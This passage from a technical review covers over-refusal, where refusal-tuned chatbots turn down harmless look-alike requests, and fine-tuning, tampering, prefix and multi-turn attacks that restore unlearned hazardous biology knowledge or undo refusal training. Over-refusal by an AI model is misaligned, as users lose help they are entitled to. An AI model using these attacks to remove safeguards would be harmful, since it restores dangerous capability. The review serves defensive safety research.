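Damage did increase with overlap. STEREO kept 32.0% of the concepts related to castles but only 1.8% of those related to dogs. However, the concepts related to "dog" include puppies and labradors, and those related to "horse" include foals and mares. Somebody who wants a model that can't draw dogs presumably doesn't want it to draw labradors either, so some of the measured damage is successful erasure. The same problem affects $\kappa$, since mares alone account for 0.78 of the 0.81 overlap for horses. Donkeys are a fairer example, and they still show the trade-off. After ESD, the model could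 still draw donkeys but also drew horses from indirect prompts. After STEREO, it no longer drew horses from those prompts, but it couldn't draw donkeys properly either.

With five more concepts, including snakes, trees and cars, the relationship was in the same direction but much weaker. The share of related concepts kept, averaged over four methods, fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as the overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The general pattern has better evidence than the exact limit. In Flux, for example, ESD kept only 36% to 41% of related concepts but at least 95% of unrelated ones.

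### Harmless requests that look harmful

Refusal tuning often makes a chatbot refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. An example is "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on 20,000 everyday instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As the models learned to refuse harmful requests, they also refused more of the harmless look-alikes.

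The explanation of Lu and colleagues is that training on one request changes the model's response to others. If $z(x)$ is the list of scores that the model gives to possible first words of its reply, the effect of training on $x$ on the response to another request $x'$ depends on

$$K(x', x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\; \nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

$K$ is large if the same changes to the weights would affect both responses. In the two-weight illustration, $K$ is the sum of the products when the two inputs are multiplied number by number. It is 0.8 for the forget input and its paraphrase, and 0 for the forget input and the harmless neighbour. In the language models, $K$ was high between harmful requests and look-alikes, and stayed high throughout refusal training. Teaching a model to refuse one kind therefore keeps pushing it to refuse the other. The same reasoning would explain why unlearning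 does the most damage near the forget set.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for features that harmful and harmless requests share. A request for help making a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and training pairs those phrases with a refusal too. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to keep only the harmless parts. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally to fetch them.

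A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before refusal training and 71.4% afterwards, even though harmless examples had four times the weight of harmful ones in the loss. After training, it also refused 45.4% of looser versions that left out more of the original details. Refusal therefore fell gradually as requests became less similar to the harmful examples, as one would expect if it spreads by similarity.

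One fix is to adjust the activations directly. Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, found that in Llama 2 7B Chat, look-alikes lie between clearly safe and clearly harmful requests. Moving all of them by the same amount away from refusal stopped the model from responding coherently. The researchers therefore trained the model to move the activations $a$ for each harmless request to

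$$a - \alpha\,\frac{R \cdot a}{\|R\|^2}\,R$$

where $R$ is the refusal direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A request that points further along $R$ gets a larger correction. This was a reasonable guide to the smallest shift that produced an answer, with a correlation of 0.63. Dabas and colleagues report fewer needless refusals after training this way, with little loss of safety.

They also found that a flat boundary in the activations perfectly separated the requests the model refused from those it answered. The refused side includes harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, so this result doesn't show that the activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Lu and colleagues report that classifiers still have trouble telling harmless look-alikes from harmful requests by their activations, which limits any fix that relies on that distinction.

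### Do better retain examples cure the problem or move it?

In the two-weight illustration, adding the neglected inputs to the training data only moves the error. Suppose the developers add the neighbour (0, 1) to the retain set, with its original output of 1 as the target. No pair of weights meets all three targets, and the best compromise by least squares is (0.18, 1.24). The neighbour's output is now 1.24 instead of 1.75, but the forget input's output rises from 0 to 0.18 and the retain input's falls from 1.4 to 1.1. Adding the paraphrase to the forget set instead is worse, because the only way to give 0 for both forget inputs is to set both weights to 0, which makes the model output 0 for everything.

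If the inputs also differed in a third number with its own weight, the model could satisfy all three demands. Whether more examples help therefore depends on whether the model can distinguish the inputs.

The Challenger experiment gives the most encouraging evidence. The researchers repeated the unlearning with richer data. They added reverse questions to the forget set and expanded the retain set with the shuttle's other history, questions of the same form and questions with the same words. JensUn++ is their own refusal-based method.

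| Method | Facts still revealed, usual data | Facts still revealed, richer data | Retained accuracy, usual data | Retained accuracy, richer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

The original model's retained accuracy was 51.1%. Gradient difference improved greatly at both forgetting and retention, so much of its apparent weakness came from the data. NPO improved only at forgetting, and the RMU model still revealed every fact under at least one wording.

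This comparison changed the forget set and the retain set together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the retain examples. Most of the test questions were also the same kinds as the new training questions, although the most distant topics and the multi-step reasoning questions appeared only in the test. The closest facts remained the hardest to protect. After four topics were unlearned in turn, accuracy on these facts fell from 44.0% to 38.7% with JensUn++ and to 17.3% with gradient difference. Accuracy on the most distant topics fell only from 57.2% to 54.6% with JensUn++.

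One drawback of a precise boundary is that it can reveal what the developers removed. Au and colleagues show that a distinctive pattern of refusals can reveal this in a language model, and *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that changes to the weights can do so in an image generator.

Xu and colleagues tested the choice of retain examples more directly. They kept the same retain set but trained more often on the examples closest to the forget set. With two reinforcement learning algorithms, the score on neighbouring facts rose from 61.6 to 67.7 and from 65.3 to 71.1, still far below the original 87.6. The average forgetting score hardly changed, but the model revealed less when asked directly and more under prompts designed to get around the unlearning. On those prompts, its score rose from 26.8 to 32.5 with one algorithm and from 31.5 to 34.0 with the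 other. Protecting the neighbouring facts seems to have made some of the forgotten facts easier to recover indirectly.

The trade-off is plainer in refusal tuning. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 everyday instructions in the retain set with 248 harmless examples built from the rewritten harmful requests. Llama 3's refusals on one set of harmless look-alikes fell from 96% to 56%, but on another test it answered 8.0% of harmful requests, up from 1.4%. The version trained on everyday instructions is a weak comparison, because it also refused 96% of school mathematics problems. Lu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on a similar number of everyday instructions, and it answered 59% to 94% of look-alikes, depending on the test.

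A second comparison avoids this difficulty by varying only how closely the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues used the loosest rewrites instead of the closest, refusals of ordinary questions rose from 21.1% to 60.3%, and the share of harmful requests answered fell from 8.0% to 4.2%. Closer harmless examples moved the boundary towards the harmful requests, so the model answered more of them.

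How the training uses the examples also matters. Lu and colleagues compared adding 250 look-alikes to the ordinary training data with using them in an earlier stage that pushed apart the activations for look-alikes and harmful requests. The table shows how often each model answered the look-alikes in OR-Bench, a separate test, followed by how often it responded safely to harmful requests.

| Model | Ordinary refusal training | Look-alikes added to the data | Activations separated first |
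|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 72% / 72% | 69% / 77% | 83% / 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34% / 95% | 53% / 95% | 71% / 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% / 93% | 59% / 91% | 85% / 91% |

Adding the look-alikes to the data clearly helped only one of the three models on this test. Separating the activations helped all three with little or no loss of safety, and the smallest model improved on both measures. But this method also lowered Llama 3's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 56% to 51%, and an AI judge preferred the modified model's answers to the ordinary version's only 46% of the time.

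The similarity $K$ may explain the difference. Ordinary training leaves harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes closely coupled, so each refusal example also makes the model more likely to refuse the look-alikes, and harmless examples have to counteract this. The earlier stage reduced the coupling, and later refusal training then spread less. More retain examples can correct the errors that developers have thought to list, but where the model represents two inputs in nearly the same way, correcting its response to one tends to disturb its response to the other.

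## What happens when different methods face the same attacks?

Unlearned models and refusal-tuned models fail in much the same way under the same attacks. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples undoes nearly all of the methods, and the most resistant one badly damages the model. Editing methods sometimes match unlearning methods at stopping a model from giving an answer, but researchers have compared the two mainly with reworded questions, which are a mild attack.

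Testing methods against the same attacks matters because results from separate papers are hard to compare. According to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), papers that propose a defence against fine-tuning often report that it withstands thousands of training steps, but outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred.

### Eight unlearning methods, eleven attacks

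Che and colleagues used eight methods to make the chat model Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology, with the same forget and retain texts each time. They saved eight versions of the model during each training run and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They tested each model with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. Two of the tampering attacks disturbed the activations, one removed the least important 15% of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model.

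The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the best version from each method. Random guessing gives 25%. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for written answers in conversation. This score drops sharply if a model stops writing fluently.

| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
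| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, seemed very effective at removing the knowledge beforehand, but the attacks then recovered all of it. With representation rerouting, the method behind circuit breakers, prompt attacks raised accuracy by two points, so someone who tested only with prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

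Some of the fine-tuning attacks used hazardous biology papers, so they could have taught the model something new. The study's best evidence that relearning is quick comes from another attack, in which a single training step on 64 passages of ordinary biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues say all their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, but their appendix lists some that took up to 50.

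TAR trains a model to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the model's accuracy by more than 10 points, but the model could barely hold a conversation, so no developer would use it. This damage alone doesn't explain the resistance, because gradient difference damaged fluency just as badly and accuracy still returned to 67% under attack. TAR's training seems to have had some effect of its own.

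### Do the attacks exploit the same weakness?

Che and colleagues also asked whether a model that resists one attack tends to resist the others. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack, and filled it with the increases in biology accuracy. They gave more weight to models with a higher unlearning score:

$$s = \frac{\left[W(M) - W(M')\right] - \left[U(M) - U(M')\right]}{W(M) - W(\text{guessing})}$$

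Here $M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the unlearned one, $W$ is accuracy on hazardous biology and $U$ is the average score on three general tests. A perfect removal scores 1. TAR lowered $W$ by 42 points but also lowered $U$ by 38, so it scored 0.09. Representation rerouting scored 0.96.

In a principal component analysis of the table, three combinations of attacks accounted for 89% of the variation. If the eleven attacks had varied equally and independently, three combinations would have accounted for about 27%. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the study, presents this as some evidence that the attacks exploit common circuitry inside the models.

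The figure probably overstates how much the attacks have in common. Success rates for the prompt attacks were closely correlated (0.78 to 0.97), so five of the eleven columns contain nearly the same information. Most rows are also successive stages of the same eight training runs. The combination that explained the most variation separated fine-tuning on biology papers from all other attacks, which suggests at least two kinds of weakness.

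The stronger of two types of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied another prompt attack, which it kept secret from most of the researchers, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models. Developers can use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, even if they never release the weights.

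### The same attacks on refusal

For the refusal half of the study, Che and colleagues used nine existing versions of Llama 3 8B, eight that refused harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. They fine-tuned the models on 16 or 64 harmful requests with answers, for 2 to 16 steps, and ran the other types of attack as before.

Attacks succeeded against all the refusal-tuned models. Fine-tuning was among the most effective, along with Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads a request over several turns of conversation. Fine-tuning outperformed the best of the five ordinary prompt attacks on every model except the uncensored one, which had little refusal left to remove.

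Three combinations of attacks accounted for 96% of the variation here, but nine models are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this. The uncensored model alone could also produce such a pattern. It already complied with harmful requests, so no attack could raise its score by much, and it would have looked resistant to all of them. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of prompt attacks in this half.

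Representation rerouting has been tested as a way to unlearn biology and as a way to stop harmful answers, and fine-tuning defeated it both times. The two tests used different scores, so we can't tell whether one version was weaker. Still, the results suggest that the method is vulnerable to fine-tuning whether developers call the result unlearning or refusal.

TAR also appears in both halves, and Hossain and colleagues included its refusal version when they ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open models. They scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. Every model, including the refusal versions of TAR and representation rerouting, scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR reached 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model. But before any attack, TAR scored about 18% on a general exam, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model, and only 8 points of that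 gap came from failing to follow the answer format. In both settings, TAR added some resistance but badly damaged the model.

### Is unlearning stronger than safety training?

Che and colleagues' unlearned and refusal-tuned models were meant to suppress different things. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used the same hazardous subjects for both. It compared three versions of the chat model Zephyr-7B: one unlearned with RMU, one unlearned with NPO, and one trained with DPO to refuse questions about those subjects. The original model answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

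| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from the middle layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing a direction from each layer's activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| A prefix found by automated search | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing 0.9% to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

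Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training. The same kinds of attack do work on both, but the methods differ in how well they resist them. RMU hid the answers best when an attacker read the model's middle layers but was the weakest against the other four attacks, where NPO was the strongest. NPO's general exam score fell from 58.1% to 52.1%, but DPO's fell further, to 49.7%, so general damage doesn't explain why NPO was more robust than DPO.

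The DPO model was also an unusual example of safety training. It was trained to prefer refusals over correct answers to questions about hazardous papers. As a result, its accuracy fell almost to chance even when it only had to pick a letter. Epifantsev and colleagues found that chatbots with ordinary refusal training usually still pick the right letter. NPO's loss is DPO's with one term removed, so two of the three methods were closely related, and it is less surprising that the same attacks worked on both.

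The success of a prefix search depends heavily on fitting it to the method. In experiments by Che and colleagues, standard prompt attacks raised RMU's accuracy only from 26% to 34%. Łucki and colleagues adapted their search to RMU, which disrupts the model when it detects a hazardous subject, and accuracy rose from 29.9% to 53.9%. The two studies used different base models, so the attack may not explain the whole gap. The prefix itself may also have supplied some of the answers. With some prefixes, the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong.

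Later work has mostly confirmed that fine-tuning is the main threat. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) combines erasure and refusal in one method and reports that relearning attacks are much stronger than prompt attacks. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that none of the methods it reviews makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

Łucki and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ten "unrelated" examples restored most of the lost knowledge, with accuracy reaching 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for DPO and 52.7% for NPO. The examples were harmless, but they came from the retain set, which covers ordinary biology, so they were related to the lost knowledge. When Dang and colleagues later fine-tuned a similar unlearned model on Wikipedia text, it recovered none of the lost knowledge.

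The two approaches also differ on prompt attacks in newer results. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), DPO typically reduced the success rate of harmful requests and jailbreaks to between 5% and 10%. Unlearning a list of harmful examples did not generalise well enough to jailbreaks. The paper's own method reduced the rate to nearly zero by making the model forget everything outside a chosen domain, including harmless abilities.

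### Editing a fact to "I don't know"

In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li and colleagues used five editing methods to replace facts with refusals and compared them with four unlearning methods. They tested the methods on 40 real-world facts learned in pretraining and 20 facts about invented contracts that they had added to the models by fine-tuning.

They measured how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the model's answer, from 0 to 1. If $F$ is this overlap for the forget set and $R$ is the overlap for other facts, a combined score is

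$$1 - F + R$$

A score of 2 would be perfect, and a score of 1 usually means the model has either forgotten nothing or stopped working. The table gives the scores for two unlearning methods and the two most successful editing methods.

| Method | Llama 2, pretrained facts | Mistral, pretrained facts | Llama 2, fine-tuned facts | Mistral, fine-tuned facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
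| DPO | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| WISE | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.07 |

AlphaEdit and WISE outperformed all the unlearning methods on pretrained facts in Llama 2. Li and colleagues state this result without limiting it to Llama 2, but gradient difference did best on Mistral and was better than both editing methods on the fine-tuned facts.

ROME and MEMIT broke Llama 2 when they had to make many separate edits. Unlearning can take fewer edits because many questions can share one refusal. When Li and colleagues merged 80 questions into 16 groups of five and made one edit per group, ROME scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, about the same as AlphaEdit's 1.64.

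AlphaEdit also held up best when questions were reworded. On Llama 2, the overlap between its output and the forgotten answers rose from 0.08 to 0.14, compared with 0.82 for the original model. The overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE, from 0.30 to 0.42 for gradient difference and from 0.36 to 0.52 for DPO. But a low overlap doesn't guarantee a sensible refusal. A model edited with AlphaEdit answered one question with a string of clock times. The answers became more relevant when the model wrote a refusal tailored to each question before the edit.

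In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) used a stricter standard. They edited a Llama 2 model trained on TOFU's invented authors and compared it with a control model that was never trained on the ones to be forgotten. A statistical test checked whether the two models scored right and wrong answers about those authors similarly. A p-value above 0.05 counted as a pass, although this means only that the test found no clear difference.

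ROME passed (p = 0.121) when the target answer was the word "dummy", but the model scored only 0.153 for general usefulness, compared with 0.614 for the control. IKE, which adds examples to the prompt without changing the weights, passed when the targets were wrong answers and scored 0.473 for usefulness. All four unlearning methods failed. Gradient ascent and gradient difference went too far, making the true answers less likely than they were under the control.

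WISE failed badly in these tests, partly because the software did not apply its edits when the model wrote out an answer. A more basic problem for unlearning is that WISE stores edits in a separate memory and leaves the main memory unchanged, so the old fact is still there however well the edited model refuses.

Neither study tested whether fine-tuning would bring the old answers back. Hossain and Kagal cite earlier work in which information deleted with ROME and MEMIT remained in the model's activations and came back when prompts were reworded. Baser and colleagues also restored most of the original answers after AlphaEdit had replaced them with new facts. An edit to "I don't know" uses the same calculation, so it may be just as reversible.

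### What would a common test need?

No published study seems to put all four techniques under one protocol. The closest ones each cover two, and none includes image models.

| Study | Techniques | Same forget set for both? | Tampering attacks? | Control model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Unlearning and refusal | No | Yes | No |
| Łucki and colleagues | Unlearning and refusal | Yes | Yes | No |
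| Li and colleagues | Editing and unlearning | Yes | Not in the main experiments | No |
| Hossain and Kagal | Editing and unlearning | Yes | No | Yes |

Testing every technique in the same way requires a forget set that suits them all, and people would be a good choice. A language model can unlearn someone's birthplace, learn a false one or refuse to discuss it, and an image model can stop drawing the person's face. Researchers could also erase one attribute, such as profession, from a model's internal representations. One person's birthplace and face reveal little about another's, which helps because Barez and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild what it lost from what it kept.

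The models should learn about these people during pretraining, since facts added by fine-tuning can be easier to remove. Researchers could pretrain a small language model and a small image model on data that includes everyone, then pretrain a second version of each without the people in the forget set, to serve as a true control. Small models may behave differently from large ones, so researchers would also need to repeat the attacks on larger models, which would not have such controls.

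Accuracy on birthplaces and recognition of faces are different measurements, but a recovery rate that subtracts the control model's accuracy would put them on the same scale:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{a_{\text{changed}} - a_{\text{control}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{control}}}$$

Each $a$ is a model's accuracy after the same attack. The score is 0 if the changed model does no better than the control, and 1 if it does as well as the original. If we use guessing as a rough substitute for a control, the results from Che and colleagues give scores of 1.00 for ELM, 0.89 for representation rerouting and 0.24 for TAR. For refusal, testers should measure separately whether the model knows the answer and whether it will give it.

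The attacks also need equal effort. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each attack on each model and counted only those that lowered the model's general exam score by at most 10%. Without that limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful had fallen from 59% to 18% on the exam, so it complied with harmful requests but was much less able to help with them. A common test should also include attacks adapted to each method and compare methods at the same level of collateral damage.

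The test should also check whether one removal undoes another. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) reports that unlearning a secret by gradient ascent destroyed the refusal behaviour a model had learned in earlier safety training. NPO damaged refusal less. RMU barely affected it, but did little to hide the secret.

Finally, researchers should train models with each loss on several tasks, and use several losses for each task. They have already tested representation rerouting for both unlearning and refusal, but different groups trained the models on different data. A planned comparison could show whether a failure comes from the loss or the task.

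## Is the shared objective the cause?

The shared objective is only part of the cause. It allows a shallow removal, because a model can satisfy the forget term without losing the knowledge behind its answers. But training seems to produce a shallow removal mainly because of the weights it starts from. The retain term explains little of the effect. Most of the evidence comes from unlearning, and much of it from small models.

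There are at least four rival explanations. One is that the failures come from the retain term, the penalty for disturbing other knowledge. Because different pieces of knowledge share weights in a network, this penalty could keep training from changing the weights that hold the knowledge being removed. If so, removals should last longer when developers reduce the penalty.

Another possible cause is the forget term, which scores only outputs or activations on sample inputs. A model could score perfectly on those samples even if what it was trained to forget is still easy to restore.

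The starting weights could also be the cause. Removal methods usually train a model briefly from weights that already hold the knowledge, so the final weights may be close to the original ones. A model trained from random weights on the same loss should not have this problem.

Finally, anything that brief fine-tuning adds may be fragile, whether it is a refusal, a new fact or a tendency not to answer. In that case, additions should be as easy to undo as removals, and the removal objective would explain little of the fragility.

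These explanations can be true together. For example, the forget term may allow a shallow solution, and the starting weights may lead training to it.

### Turning down the retain term

Deeb and Roger tested the effect of the retain term by using RMU to make Llama 3 8B unlearn the years of historical events, with weights on the term ranging from 1,000 down to 0. Smaller weights made the unlearning stronger but did more damage to the model's other knowledge. Even when accuracy on retained questions had fallen to 25%, the level of guessing, fine-tuning on other events still restored most of the forgotten years. In their wider tests, they often recovered facts that had been unlearned with no retain term. They conclude that the need to preserve other knowledge is not what stops these methods from removing information.

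The cases where recovery failed are hard to interpret. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a relearning attack on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B unlearned on WMDP. The RMU version regained 27 points of accuracy. Versions whose internal behaviour on general text had changed greatly regained little, but only because they no longer worked properly. A model that resists relearning after unlearning without a retain term may therefore just be broken. This makes Deeb and Roger's results more convincing, since they found recovery and such damage would have hidden it.

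In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on methods with and without a retain term. Gradient ascent is gradient difference without the retain term, so the two can be compared directly. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how readily two Llama 3.2 models reproduced the forgotten answers about TOFU's invented authors before and after fine-tuning on a mixture of forget and retain examples.

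| Method | Retain term | 1B model, before | 1B model, after | 3B model, before | 3B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | No | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.120 | 0.497 |
| Gradient difference | Yes | 0.123 | 0.441 | 0.195 | 0.553 |
| Control model | – | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.082 |

The scores rose by almost the same amount with and without the retain term, but this didn't hold for other attacks. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned only on forget examples, the scores recovered less after gradient ascent, and when they fine-tuned only on retain examples, the scores recovered more. Gradient ascent had also damaged the models much more, which may have limited recovery in the attack with forget examples.

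Protecting other knowledge does make a removal somewhat less durable. Chen and colleagues also built a method that deletes weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. On the 1B model, the forgotten answers' score rose by an average of 0.029 across three attacks. When they added a penalty for deleting weights important to the retain set, the rise doubled to 0.058, but the model was also more useful. Both figures are well below the 0.122 to 0.420 for the four methods that change the weights by training, so most of the fragility must have causes other than the demand to retain other knowledge.

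The best theoretical case for blaming the retain term is in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* by Chang and Khanna (2026). They study training that lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set, close to the original weights. Let $w$ be the distance and direction the weights have moved. On average, a training step multiplies $w$ by

$$J = I - \eta(1-a)H_R + \eta\,a\,H_F$$

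where $\eta$ is the step size, $a$ is the weight on forgetting, and $H_R$ and $H_F$ describe how sharply the two losses curve in each direction. Suppose both sets depend on the weights in the same way, so that $H_R = H_F = H$. Then $J = I - \eta(1-2a)H$, and if $a$ is below one half, small steps bring the weights back to where they started. If the two sets depend on different directions, nothing cancels the push to forget.

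This could explain why knowledge close to the retain set is hard to remove. However, the analysis addresses only whether the weights move from their old position, and they can move without the model losing the knowledge. Judging by the damage, the weights had clearly moved in the models that Deeb and Roger trained with little or no weight on the retain loss, but those models still had many of the facts.

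Leaving out the retain term doesn't always remove the pressure to preserve the rest of the model, either, because developers can stop training before the damage grows, as they do with ESD. In the runs where retained accuracy fell to chance, nothing was protecting the rest of the model, which is why those runs are so informative.

### The same outputs from different starting weights

If the problem is that forget terms score outputs too crudely, a better target should help. The ideal target would be the outputs of a model that never saw the material. Lee and colleagues tested this target with models small enough that they could do the pretraining themselves.

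They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a control on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's predictions on text in both languages, with the loss

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}\left(p_{\text{control}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x)\right)\right]$$

A model with random weights received the same training. The loss fell almost to zero for both models, so both came to behave like a model that had never learned Korean.

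The researchers then fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps, using ten different learning rates and keeping the best result at each point. The formerly bilingual model picked up Korean much faster than the control. The imitator that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the control. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

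The two imitators had the same loss function, targets and training text, so the objective can't account for the difference between them. It did allow the difference, because a model could reach a loss near zero with its Korean intact. The starting weights determined which kind of model training produced.

The length of the training probably doesn't explain why the ability survived. In the arithmetic experiment, the imitation lasted 1,000 steps, as many as the original training, with the same number of examples per step. Training from existing weights can therefore leave an ability in place even when the training isn't brief. Lee and colleagues also damaged the old weights by varying amounts before the imitation. More damage generally made relearning slower, as one would expect if the surviving ability came from the old weights.

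These experiments tested broad abilities in small models, so individual facts in a large model might behave differently. Fine-tuning also trained the models on Korean directly, but the control shows how fast a model learns Korean from scratch.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove a related result for classifiers. Their models compute a vector of features $\phi(x)$ for each input and multiply it by a final matrix to get the outputs. Suppose an unlearned model and a retrained one give identical outputs on $N$ inputs but use different features. Take one training step on input $i$, changing only the final matrix. In each model, the output for another input $j$ then changes in proportion to $\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)$. Adding up the resulting disagreements gives

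$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\|F_{\text{retrained},i} - F_{\text{unlearned},i}\|^2}{\eta^2\|g_i\|^2} = \left\|\Phi_{\text{retrained}}\Phi_{\text{retrained}}^{\top} - \Phi_{\text{unlearned}}\Phi_{\text{unlearned}}^{\top}\right\|^2$$

Here $F_i$ contains all the outputs after a step on input $i$, $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, and the rows of $\Phi$ are the feature vectors. The right-hand side is zero only if the feature vectors of every pair of inputs have the same dot product in both models. Otherwise, two models that give the same answer to every input can give different answers after a single step.

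Dolgova and colleagues also tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers. Unlearned models that did well on the standard tests often lacked features that the retrained models had. Models with a larger mismatch diverged further from the retrained ones when training continued.

### How training can choose the shallow route

A made-up model shows how a shallow removal can arise with no retain term. It is an illustration, not evidence about real networks.

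The model stores a hundred facts, and its output for fact $i$ is $g\,k_i$. Each $k_i$ belongs to one fact, while all the facts share $g$, which works like a volume control. Every number starts at 1, so every output is 1. To forget the facts, the developers minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{100}(g\,k_i)^2$$

If the training steps are very small, the numbers change at the rates

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -g\sum_i k_i^2, \qquad \frac{dk_i}{dt} = -g^2 k_i$$

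At the start, $g$ falls a hundred times as fast as any $k_i$, because all hundred facts push it down. Under these equations, $g^2$ and $\sum k_i^2$ fall at the same rate, so $g^2 - \sum k_i^2$ stays at its initial value of $-99$. By the time $g$ reaches 0, $\sum k_i^2$ has fallen only from 100 to 99, and each $k_i$ is still 0.995. All the outputs are then 0, but the model has kept nearly everything specific to each fact.

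Now suppose an attacker retrains some of the facts until their outputs are 1 again.

| Stage | $g$ | $k_i$ of the other facts | Output for the other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After unlearning | 0 | 0.995 | 0 |
| After retraining one fact | 0.79 | 0.995 | 0.78 |
| After retraining ten facts | 0.96 | 0.995 | 0.96 |

Retraining the model on one fact also raises its suppressed outputs for the other 99. In a control model that had never learned those 99 facts, their $k_i$ would be 0, so their outputs would stay at 0.

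Setting every $k_i$ to 0 and leaving $g$ at 1 would also give a loss of zero, and then retraining one fact would restore none of the others. Training from the existing weights instead reaches the shallow solution, turning down $g$, because that is the quickest way to lower the loss.

A retain term can make this removal deeper. If another hundred facts share $g$ and must keep an output of 1, $g$ can't fall to 0, so the only way to satisfy both demands is to set every forgotten $k_i$ to 0. Training eventually reaches this solution, with $g$ at about 0.71 and the retained facts' own numbers at about 1.41. A real network has other options, such as adding something that counteracts the forgotten facts, so a retain term won't necessarily have this effect.

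### Shared weights in a real model

Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, describe a real case in which removed facts come back because they share numbers with other facts. They studied knowledge-graph embeddings, models that rank facts such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" for search and recommendation. Such a model stores a list of numbers for each entity (Curie, Warsaw) and each relation (born in), and computes a fact's score from the lists for its two entities and its relation.

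The unlearning method makes the model forget a fact by changing the lists for the fact's entities, which also worsens the scores of other true facts about them. When the owner later trains the model on old and new true facts, training repairs those scores by moving the lists back. This also brings back the forgotten fact, even though it isn't in the training data.

Facts in a graph help to predict one another, so even a retrained model recovers some facts it never saw. Fazel and colleagues therefore counted only the recovery beyond that of a retrained control. In one test, a method called GraphDPO regained about as much as it had removed. Most of the recovery came through the entity lists rather than the relation lists. They then built a method that accounts for the later repair, and its excess recovery was 46% to 82% lower than that of the strongest existing method. This is good evidence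 that they had found the mechanism.

In these models, collateral damage causes the relearning, because later training undoes the removal while repairing the damage. A good retain term leaves less to repair, so it should make the removal last longer.

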